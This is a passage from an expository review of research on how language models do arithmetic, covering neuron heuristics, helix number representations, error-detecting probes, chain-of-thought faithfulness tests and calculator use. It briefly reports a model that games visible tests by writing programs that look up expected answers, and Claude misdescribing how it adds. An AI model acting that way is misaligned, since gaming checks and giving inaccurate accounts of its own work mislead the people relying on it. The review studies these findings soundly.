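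A rule like this is too broad to give an exact answer, but several together can. If one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results from 130 to 165, and a third for results that end in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call a collection of such rules a *bag of heuristics*.

To test whether the model depends on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons that implement a single rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because several rules apply to each one. Switching off the neurons for all the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules.

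On average, the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had a larger number of relevant neurons than the ones it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But for the wrong ones, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier method during training. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training. At every stage they examined, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so the model seems to have relied on partial rules since it could first do arithmetic.

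Researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a rule, but people had defined the rules after looking at the neurons' activity. A neuron also counted as a match even if its activity overlapped the expected pattern by only just over 60%, so the real rules may be messier than the labels suggest.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly structure in similar models. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and looked most closely at GPT-J. They found that they could approximate its hidden state for a number a by a weighted combination of

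a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair acts like a dial whose hand goes round once every T numbers. When T is 10, the number 36 is at position 6, as are 26 and 46. When T is 100, it is at position 36. When T is 2, the dial separates even numbers from odd ones. The remaining term, a, increases linearly with the number. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, which is Kantamneni and Tegmark's name for the whole structure.

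Dials make addition easy. For 36 + 59, the 10-dial starts at 6 and turns 9 places, passing 0 and stopping at 5. The 100-dial starts at 36 and turns 59 places to 95. The straight-line term distinguishes 95 from 195, which has the same position on every dial.

In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then represent the sum as a helix, and later layers turn it into an answer.

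Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether GPT-J depends on the helix. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, then replaced its hidden state for that number. Patching in the full state for the original number raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. A helix fitted with nine terms raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose nine-dimensional summary of the state raised it by 6.13. As a control, they fitted a helix to the same numbers in a random order. It had no useful effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

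They suggest that dials protect the model from small errors. On a line from 0 to 100, neighbouring numbers are 1% of the line's length apart, but on a dial that repeats every 10 numbers, they are a tenth of a turn apart. To test this, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers. The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.997, but adding along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

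One important step is missing from this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network combines two dials with a trigonometric identity,

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

but they could not find this calculation in GPT-J. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which may use other methods too. And on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary.

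### Rough size and last digit in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, as they report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. This substitute is made of 30 million *features*, which often respond to recognisable things. They then traced which features influenced which others, and tested some of these links by changing the features in Claude itself.

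On one path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate one that works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. One case was a list of astronomical measurements in which a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit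 matches that of 9 + 9 = 18, which is good evidence that Claude was using the table.

Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a calculation with two operations. For (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push Claude towards writing 9. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, seem to make it use the 9 in the multiplication instead, and it correctly writes 27. They call this result suggestive.

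When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before. Claude's description is partly right, since one path does combine the 6 and the 9, but the other path roughly estimates the whole sum instead of carrying a 1.

This is probably because Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add by being trained to predict the right number. Nothing in that training requires its explanation to match its method. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated, especially if it describes the standard textbook method.

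This is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes. The substitute network also copies Claude imperfectly, so they could have missed a carry. Anthropic says people need a few hours to understand the results for even a short prompt.

### Do these methods count as execution?

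All of these methods count as execution, since execution can use any method. It is harder to decide whether they are algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", while Kantamneni and Tegmark see evidence that models learn "complex mathematical algorithms".

The two studies' findings about what is inside the networks are closer than these conclusions suggest. A neuron that favours results ending in 5 follows a partial rule and also responds to one position on a 10-dial. A neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 gives a rough size, like the estimate in Claude. Researchers could see the same network as a collection of rules when they study its neurons and as a set of dials when they study how it represents numbers.

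Combining a rough size with an exact last digit can also be a sound procedure. If the last digit is right, the possible answers are 10 apart: 85, 95, 105 and so on. The one nearest to the estimate is correct whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If the correct sum is 95, an estimate of 92 gives 95, but an estimate of 89 gives 85. This method covers all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 with a table of 100 one-digit sums and a fairly good estimate, so it is far more general than memorising every answer.

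GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced these errors to the final step, where GPT-J gives high logits to numbers that are 10 apart and slightly favours smaller ones. They had first suspected a failure to carry, but ruled it out because answers that were 10 too small were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry. The lack of a significant difference does not completely rule out carrying errors.

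These procedures may apply only to a narrow range of numbers. GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones. Nikankin and colleagues studied only answers that fit in one token, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, and neither account explains how a model adds two 20-digit numbers.

Partial rules can also fall short of a calculation, as a more recent experiment shows. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a person would convert both to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models do the same. They measured how far apart two quantities are by

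margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is about −0.04, which means that 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models did well when the margin was large but much worse when it was close to zero.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base would prefer one metric length over another. The margin between the lengths alone explained 69% of the variation in its preferences, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. For nearly equal lengths, the margin explained 2% and the cues 76%. The 2% is low partly because the margin hardly varies among such pairs. But if the model converted the units exactly, there would be no reason for either cue to predict its preferences in these cases. Changing the parts of the hidden states that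 represent the cues also shifted the models' answers. The models therefore seem to use the number and the unit as separate cues, which usually gives the right answer without an exact conversion.

### Finding the correct sum behind a wrong answer

If a network calculates by combining partial results, it could have most of what it needs for the right answer and still write the wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, 2025) looked for signs of this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave the model sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000 and examined its hidden states just before it wrote the answer.

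Gemma writes one digit at a time, so they trained probes to predict the first digit of the total. One of these used the idea of a dial. It has two learned vectors, w₁ and w₂, and takes the two products w₁ · h and w₂ · h as the coordinates of a point. If θ is the angle of that point around the origin, the predicted digit is

10θ / 2π

rounded to a whole digit. In the last few layers, this probe predicted the digit that Gemma was about to write about 92% of the time. It did as well as a small neural network with 512 units in its middle layer, while a probe that looked for digits along a straight line did poorly.

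Sun and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe to predict the first digit of the correct total. All but the straight-line probe were also right more than 90% of the time. Gemma had answered about half of these sums wrongly, so a probe that only copied its answers would have scored about 50%. Even if a probe was right on every sum Gemma answered correctly, it would need to find the true digit in at least 80% of the sums Gemma got wrong to reach 90% overall.

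Probes could also detect Gemma's errors. One method compared a probe for Gemma's answer with a probe for the correct answer, and the other used a single probe trained to predict whether Gemma would be right. Most versions were over 90% accurate, and the best reached about 95%. Results were similar for Phi-3, a Microsoft model with a different design.

These figures come from a sample chosen to contain many errors, but Gemma gets only about 1% of such sums wrong. In 10,000 ordinary sums it would make about 104 errors, and a detector that was 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch about 99 of them. The detector would also flag about 495 of the 9,896 correct answers, so only one in six of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

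### Could the probe be doing the addition?

The model's hidden states contain information about the two numbers being added, so a probe trained to predict the correct total might learn to add them itself. Its success would then not be evidence that the model had computed the total.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were adding the two numbers themselves. At layer 5 of Gemma's 26 layers, probes could already recover the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could not predict the total accurately until much later in the network. If the probes could add the numbers themselves, they should have predicted the total accurately at layer 5.

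This makes it unlikely that the probes did the whole addition, but they may have done part of it. Later layers might hold the numbers in a form that is easier to add, or a rough total that the probes learn to make more precise. Sun and colleagues think the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, and do not claim that Gemma stores a clean copy of the correct answer.

The dial probe's simplicity is somewhat reassuring, but even it can do a little arithmetic. Suppose a hidden state contains one dial hand pointing to 2 and another pointing to 4. If the probe adds the hands as arrows, the result points to 3, which is half of 2 + 4. The resulting angle therefore contains information about the sum, even though the network never added the numbers.

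The detectors could also have learned to recognise difficult sums, such as those with the borderline carries that Wen and colleagues studied. Sun and colleagues chose their correctly answered sums at random, so most were probably easier than the ones Gemma got wrong. A detector that recognised borderline carries could have predicted many of the errors without finding the correct total. Comparing right and wrong answers to equally difficult sums would test this.

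Patching would give stronger evidence than any probe. If changing the part of the hidden state that a probe reads also changed Gemma's answer in the expected way, the network would have to be using that information. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for the helix, but Sun and colleagues only read the hidden states.

### From detecting errors to correcting them

The probes also worked when Gemma wrote out its reasoning. Sun and colleagues took GSM8K problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. In one problem, Sarah has 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of different flours. The correct total is 2,645, but Gemma got 2,745.

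Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these written steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves. Gemma therefore seems to represent a sum in much the same way whether it appears alone or in the middle of a solution. In a harder test, where Gemma reasoned in ordinary sentences, the best detector was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

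Sun and colleagues then used a detector to flag steps that Gemma should redo. After each flagged step, they added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma repeat the calculation. The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong. With the best wording, Gemma corrected 21 of the 178 (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. When told that the step was definitely wrong, Gemma corrected only 16 and changed one correct answer to a wrong one.

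Finding an error was therefore much easier than getting Gemma to fix it. A probe can often find the correct digit in Gemma's hidden states, but Gemma usually fails to write it when given a second chance. A calculator would have corrected all 178 steps, since each was a simple addition that Gemma had already written out.

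## Whether the final answer depends on the equation written before it

A model that writes 12/60 = 0.2 and then 0.2 × 50 = 10 may have calculated the 10 from the 0.2, or it may have worked out the 10 while reading the question and written the steps only because solutions usually contain them. The text would look the same either way, so experimenters change one of the steps and see whether the answer changes with it.

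### Changing one number

Suppose an experimenter changes Weng's pay per minute from 0.2 to 0.3, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. The altered step leads to 0.3 × 50 = 15. In general, if the original steps lead to an answer y and the altered steps lead to y′, the final answer is faithful to the written steps to the extent that the model switches from y to y′.

If the model answers 15, the altered number caused the wrong answer, because nothing else changed. The model also did the multiplication correctly.

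The model might instead write that 12/60 is really 0.2, so Weng earns $10. This is the original answer, but the model read and corrected the altered step, and the 10 follows from the corrected steps.

A third possibility is that the model writes 0.3 × 50 = 10, or just states that she earns $10. The 10 cannot have come from the 0.3, so the model must have found it another way, probably from the question, which is still in the text. This silent correction shows that the model can reach the answer without the written rate. The model may still have used the rate in the original run, since it might use a written number that looks right and go back to the question when one looks wrong.

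The model could also answer 14, either because it followed the altered step but multiplied incorrectly or because the change caused an error in some other way. Studies that record only whether the answer changed, or whether it became wrong, don't distinguish 14 from 15.

### When each value appears inside the model

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, looked for the moment at which a model works out each value. They used problems with chained variables, such as

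A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

Three solved examples in the prompt showed the model how to set out its working. Here it has to copy both equations, write "B = 5", return to the equation for A, rewrite it as "A = 1 + 5" and finish with "A = 6". Every value is a single digit. The hardest problems take three calculations, and some include a variable C that doesn't affect the answer. The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer and token position to read a variable's value from the hidden state. If the probes could read A before the model wrote anything, the steps might only be an explanation of an answer it already had.

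The two versions of the study disagree about this. According to the preprint, models solve the one-step parts of a problem before they start writing. In the published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), Kudo and colleagues report that models work out the values as they write. The table gives the best accuracy of the probes for Qwen2.5-7B before its first written step:

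| Value | Calculations needed | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A | 2 | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C (not needed for the answer) | 1 | 99.1% | 43.7% |

A change in the probes' training probably explains the difference. For the published version, the researchers kept every calculation in the training problems out of the test problems. The preprint mentions no such precaution. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two single digits have a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would contain most of them many times. The earlier probes could therefore have memorised the answers instead of reading them from the model.

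The new figures are still consistent with some early calculation, because 50.5% is far above the 10% expected from guessing a digit at random. For A, there is almost no sign of early calculation. Five of the nine models tested have exactly the same score for A, 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always choosing the most common digit. Once the models were writing, the probes could read B around "B = 5" and A around "A = 6", typically a few tokens before the digit itself.

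A probe can read a value that the model doesn't use, so Kudo and colleagues also patched hidden states from one problem into another. When Qwen2.5-7B was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", patching the earlier step "B = 5" changed what it wrote, but patching "B = 2 + 3" hardly did. The model was apparently copying the written result, not adding 2 and 3 again. The final answer depended strongly on the later steps and very little on the question.

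In an experiment from the preprint, Kudo and colleagues made the written steps conflict with the model's internal state. The question contained B = 2 + 4, but they patched in states from a question with B = 2 + 3. When the model wrote its own steps, it always reached the answer to the question with B = 2 + 3. When the researchers supplied the steps for B = 2 + 4, the answer matched those steps in all 2,000 problems.

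This is strong evidence that the final number in this task comes from the written steps. Qwen2.5-7B didn't need the steps for most of the problems, since it solved 77.8% of them when it had to answer without any. However, the task makes it easy to depend on the steps. The supplied steps end with "A = 1 + 6", which leaves the model only one small sum to do, and the examples in the prompt show exactly what to write.

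The experiments also show only which numbers the model uses, not how it gets 5 from 2 + 3. When Claude described its own addition inaccurately, it was describing how it does a single step like this.

### Inserted mistakes and shortened reasoning

Word problems give a model more ways to reach an answer without following the steps it wrote. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67% instead of its original answer of 7.2%.

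That question comes from AQuA, the set of algebra problems. The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, more than on any other set, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

Lanham and colleagues also gave models of different sizes sums of 2 to 16 numbers, and compared each model's answers with and without written reasoning. Larger models gave the same answer more often, and the two answers also agreed more often on easier sums. The researchers take this as a sign of less faithful reasoning, but a model that can add the numbers either way will give the same answer whether or not it uses what it writes. If a model is right with probability a when it answers directly and b when it writes out its steps, the two answers must agree at least

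a + b − 1

of the time. Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8% of the chained-variable problems without steps and 100% with them, so its answers must have agreed at least 77.8% of the time. By this measure, most of its written steps would look unfaithful, yet the patching experiments show that it used them. The measure shows how often a model needs its steps, which is a different thing from how often it uses them.

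Models sometimes choose an answer before writing the reasoning for it. Kudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cox (2025) predicted a model's answers to some two-choice questions from its internal state before it wrote any reasoning. These included questions about sport, which a model can answer from memory. The prediction worked poorly on a logic task that had to be solved step by step. The clearest example in arithmetic is still Claude working backwards from a hint.

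### Easy problems and hard ones

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a large-scale version of the test described for Weng's pay. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, changed a number in one step, deleted the rest of the solution and had the model continue. Only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer on GSM8K, compared with 64.5% on a harder set of pure arithmetic problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were about 12% and 78%. The size of the change made little difference, as the share of wrong answers on each set varied by no more than 4 percentage points whether the researchers added 1 to the number or more than doubled it.

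On GSM8K, Gemma reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases and corrected it openly in 1.6%. These two figures are less certain than the share of wrong answers, because another language model classified whether each correction was silent. Across all the datasets, changing that model's instructions moved the share of right answers classified as silent corrections from 4.0% to 89.2%. But two people who labelled a sample of 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error.

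Jia and Mu describe the steps on easy problems as "decorative". Their test doesn't establish this, because the model could still recompute the correct value from the question without writing it down. Some altered steps may also have kept the correct result. If an experimenter changes 12/60 = 0.2 to 12/70 = 0.2, the model can use the 0.2 and reach the correct answer, 10, while relying entirely on the written text.

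These results therefore differ less from the chained-variable experiments than they appear to. Kudo and colleagues gave the model a complete, consistent set of steps, which left it a single sum to do. Jia and Mu altered one step and let the model write freely afterwards. If the problem is easy for the model, it can use that further writing to recover from the change. On hard arithmetic it probably can't redo the earlier work without writing it down, so it has to rely on the altered number.

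### Copying an answer from the last line

A final number can also depend on the written text without depending on the equations in it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct solutions to GSM8K problems but replaced the answer in the last line with a wrong number. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong number in all 200 cases, although it was right 99% of the time when the last line was correct. The larger Qwen2.5-32B repeated it in one of 100 cases. In the opposite test, with wrong steps and a correct last line, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer 95% of the time.

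A study that alters the end of a solution may therefore be measuring whether the model copies the stated answer. When Garcia introduced errors into the last third of each solution, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy dropped by 76 percentage points, but the same kind of errors lowered it by only 4 points once he had removed the line stating the answer. Changing Weng's rate per minute avoids this problem because the experimenter deletes everything after the changed rate, including the final answer. The chained-variable problems also avoid it because the supplied steps stop before the value of A.

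### Reasoning models usually notice

Models trained to reason at length recover from most inserted mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine such models with up to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 competition mathematics problems that every model had solved, inserted a wrong step or an invented fact at one of five points in each model's own reasoning, and sampled eight continuations. Most models reached the right answer in a majority of the continuations for nearly every problem. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

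The models usually corrected inserted errors in writing. One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front of it. The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the conditions in the problem, and reached the original answer. It was clearly responding to the false rule, so the unchanged answer in this case is not evidence that the model's answers are unaffected by what it has written.

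The recovery rate may be somewhat too high, because a language model wrote the supposedly wrong steps and some of them may have been correct. In the example that von Recum and colleagues give, the supposedly wrong step is correct. It states that the new number is 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original, which matches the problem exactly.

Jia and Mu also tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on GSM8K. They altered steps in the solution that the model writes after its long reasoning trace, and only 5.1% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. If the trace was still in the text, the model could have taken the correct value from there. The final answer would then depend on written steps in the trace rather than on the altered ones.

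### Is a program's answer faithful by construction?

If an interpreter produces the final number, there seems to be nothing left to test. Lanham and colleagues describe a method by Lyu and colleagues (2023), *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which the model writes a program and running it gives the answer. The argument that this makes the answer faithful by construction goes roughly as follows:

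1. The interpreter receives only the program. It has no access to the question or to the model's internal states.
2. The final answer is whatever the interpreter returns.
3. The program therefore produced the answer.

This is correct, and it is a stronger guarantee than any experiment on a model's own arithmetic can give. But it covers only the link between the program and the number, not why the model wrote that program. Lanham and colleagues note that methods like this may still suffer from reasoning made up after the fact.

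Four possible programs for Weng's problem show what the argument covers. The last two columns give the results when someone changes the wage or the time and runs the same program again:

| What the program returns | Original problem | Wage changed to $24 | Time changed to 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wage * minutes / 60` | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| `10` | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| `wage * minutes` | 600 | 1,200 | 480 |
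| `60 - minutes` | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The first program is correct. The second prints a number that the model has already guessed or worked out. Changing the 10 to 11 would change the answer to 11, so the argument holds for this program too, but the interpreter has calculated nothing. Whether the 10 came from a sound calculation depends on what the model did beforehand, so all the earlier doubts about written reasoning apply here too.

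Researchers have started to check for such programs. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* includes auditing instructions that distinguish programs that print an answer without computing it from programs that solve the problem independently. Two labels in between cover programs that take part of their answer from the model's reasoning. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) has a category for code that does a real calculation but then returns a fixed number instead of the result.

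Training can encourage this. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small Google model, Gemma3-4B, that was trained to program with rewards for passing tests it could see. In its reasoning, it often wrote only general remarks about debugging, and then it wrote a program that looked up the expected answers in a table. Such programs pass the visible tests but fail on new inputs.

The third program leaves out the conversion from minutes to hours, and the interpreter runs it without error. Its answer, 600, is wrong but faithful to the program. This case doesn't count against the argument, because faithfulness doesn't guarantee correctness. It also shows a practical advantage: anyone who reads the program can see where the 600 came from and what is missing.

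The fourth program subtracts the minutes worked from the minutes in an hour, which happens to give the right answer. It is a counterexample to a stronger claim in *Fact* (2024), which describes a system that has GPT-3.5 write programs to answer questions about images. According to the paper, a program that produces the correct answer "guarantees the fidelity of its reasoning process". If fidelity means only that the program produced the answer, programs with wrong answers have it too. If it means that the reasoning is sound, the claim is false, because `60 - minutes` gets the right answer by unsound reasoning. The system keeps programs whose output matches the expected answer, so it could keep programs like this one. Training on final answers can likewise reward programs that are right by accident.

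Rerunning a program with different inputs reveals whether it only prints a fixed number or got the right answer through a lucky subtraction, if someone knows the right answers for the new inputs. It can't show whether the model had already predicted an answer before writing the program, but if the program is correct, that prediction doesn't affect the result. A model could wrongly predict that Weng earns $12 and then write `wage * minutes / 60`, and the interpreter would still return 10.

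## Models that choose when to use a calculator or run code

In PAL, Gao and colleagues' software ran every program Codex wrote. A current assistant can usually choose how to calculate. If asked for 4,716 × 50/60, it can write out the steps, send the expression to a tool, or answer at once. This choice can cause errors, because the assistant may skip a tool it needs. It may also send the wrong expression, or receive the correct value and then write a different one.

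### One call, step by step

Suppose a shopper has $32, spends $3 and $2 on bread and a candy bar, and then spends a third of what is left on a turkey. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *CALC-X and CALCFORMERS*, use this problem to show how a call works:

1. The model writes "32-3-2=", followed by the same expression between two tags that mark it as input for a calculator.
2. When the closing tag appears, the software running the model stops generating text.
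3. The calculator evaluates the expression and returns 27.
4. The software adds 27 to the text, inside tags of its own.
5. The model resumes, writes "$27" in its sentence, and goes on to set up 27/3.

Two more calls give $9 for the turkey and $18 left over. The calculator in Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K experiments worked much the same way. In step 5, the model still has to copy the 27 by predicting tokens, so an exact result can turn into a wrong answer.

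### Learning from examples of calls

Kadlčík and colleagues converted seven sets of maths problems into this format, which gave them over 300,000 examples. They fine-tuned T5 models on solutions containing calls and trained comparison models on the original datasets. These are the percentages of problems that the 3-billion-parameter models solved:

| Problems | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
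| GSM8K | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Ape210K (translated from Chinese) | 20.8 | 53.8 |
| MAWPS | 16.0 | 49.0 |
| SVAMP | 24.7 | 44.7 |
| ASDiv-A | 37.0 | 66.8 |
| AQuA | 33.5 | 33.5 |

Across the models and datasets, the calculator roughly doubled accuracy, except on AQuA. AQuA's solutions are informal prose, and the conversion software could only find calculations written with an equals sign, so it inserted an average of 1.6 calculator calls per solution. Models trained on these solutions used the calculator inconsistently on AQuA's test questions because they had learned when to call it from where those calls appeared.

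Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did without worked solutions. They had GPT-J insert calls into ordinary web text and kept those that helped it predict the words that followed. One sentence says that out of 1,400 participants, 400, or 29%, passed a test. A call for 400/1400 just before the "29%" returns 0.29, which makes "29" easier to predict. The researchers kept a call if

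L(without result) − L(with result) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold and L is the model's loss on the next few tokens, with the nearest ones counting most. The first token has a third of the weight. If the result raised its probability from 0.05 to 0.95 and changed nothing else, L would fall by ln(0.95/0.05)/3, or about 0.98. For the first term, they used the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. Otherwise a call could pass because the expression itself gave a hint.

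Useful calculations are rare in web text, and more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand calls. Fine-tuning on the calls for all the tools still made a large difference to GPT-J's scores:

| Problems | Original GPT-J | Fine-tuned, calls blocked | Fine-tuned, calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 7.5% | 14.8% | 40.4% |
| SVAMP | 5.2% | 6.3% | 29.4% |
| MAWPS | 9.9% | 15.0% | 44.0% |

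The last two columns are the fairer comparison because the model's parameters are the same in both. The model called the calculator for 97.9% of these problems, partly because the researchers' software started a call whenever the call marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, not only when it was the most likely. On a set of factual questions, the model called a tool only 40.3% of the time without this rule, and it tended to do so on questions it would otherwise have answered badly. With the rule, it called a tool 98.1% of the time and was no longer selective. The scores therefore show that the model could use a calculator, but they give little evidence about whether it could choose when to use one.

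### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of calls. The model attempts a problem several times, software scores each final answer, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. A common method gives an attempt with reward r the weight

(r − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If one attempt in four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the right one gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the right attempt used the calculator, calling it becomes more likely. If every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from. This is a problem for a model that can't do the arithmetic itself and hardly ever tries the calculator.

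Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* by forcing some calls. They made a second version of each attempt, with a call inserted where the word "calculate" would have fitted. When all the ordinary attempts failed, they trained on the second versions, weighting each by how much the forced call had improved the reward.

They also replaced the written call with extra outputs beside the model's usual tokens, one of which opens a calculator. The model can then choose only among the calculator's buttons until it selects the equals sign, which returns the result and switches back to text. Initially, they made the output that opens the calculator about as likely as the word for a calculator.

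These are the percentages that Qwen2.5-7B solved after different kinds of training:

| Type of call and training | Arithmetic | Countdown | GSM8K with larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written calls, ordinary rewards | 80.3 | 60.7 | 33.3 |
| Written calls, some forced | 64.9 | 55.2 | 52.3 |
| Buttons, some forced | 78.1 | 84.3 | 53.7 |

In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target, as in 2,900 + 4 − 1,205 − 5,911 = −4,212. The model usually needs several tries, each guided by the last result, and the buttons added 29 points. They added little on the word problems, where nearly all the improvement came from the forced calls. Ordinary training with written calls did slightly better on plain arithmetic, so the buttons seem most useful when each calculation depends on the one before.

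Yue and colleagues also fine-tuned some models on sample calls before the reinforcement learning. On Countdown, these models sometimes did part of a calculation in their text, got it wrong, and entered the wrong value into the calculator.

### Calls that models fail to make

In Bie and colleagues' tests of long additions, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that stayed accurate usually wrote a short Python script to add the numbers. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying the result.

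In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to call a calculator when it would correct their answer. They tested models with no calculator, with a compulsory one, and with an optional one. In one test, models squared numbers of 4 to 40 digits. Making Mistral Small 3.1 use the calculator corrected 656 of its 1,000 answers. When the calculator was optional, the model used it on only 351 of those 656 problems and scored 35%. It also used it on 204 problems where this did not help. GPT-5.5 also missed many helpful calls on GSM-Hard.

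On multiplication, by contrast, most of the models called the calculator nearly every time. Wu and colleagues count many of these calls as unnecessary, but the calculator was exact and free to use. Calling it every time is a sensible policy for a model that handles the results properly, because an unnecessary call only adds a line of text, while skipping a needed one can lead to a wrong answer.

The wording of the instructions can determine whether a model uses a calculator at all. In an experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma 3 model learning from another model never called the calculator when given instructions written for Qwen3. With revised instructions, it initially called it on 12.2% of problems, compared with 1.4% for the model it was learning from.

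Telling a model to make fewer tool calls also removes useful ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* on 15 kinds of task, including arithmetic, factual questions and tracing programs. When the prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen3-4B made fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks. Its accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each reduction of one call per task.

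The same researchers trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states, before it wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task the model would fail without a tool and one it would not, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the type of task, since the hard factual questions were about invented things that no model could know. The researchers also used the probe's prediction to start each response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", or its opposite, which cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

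### Results that models ignore

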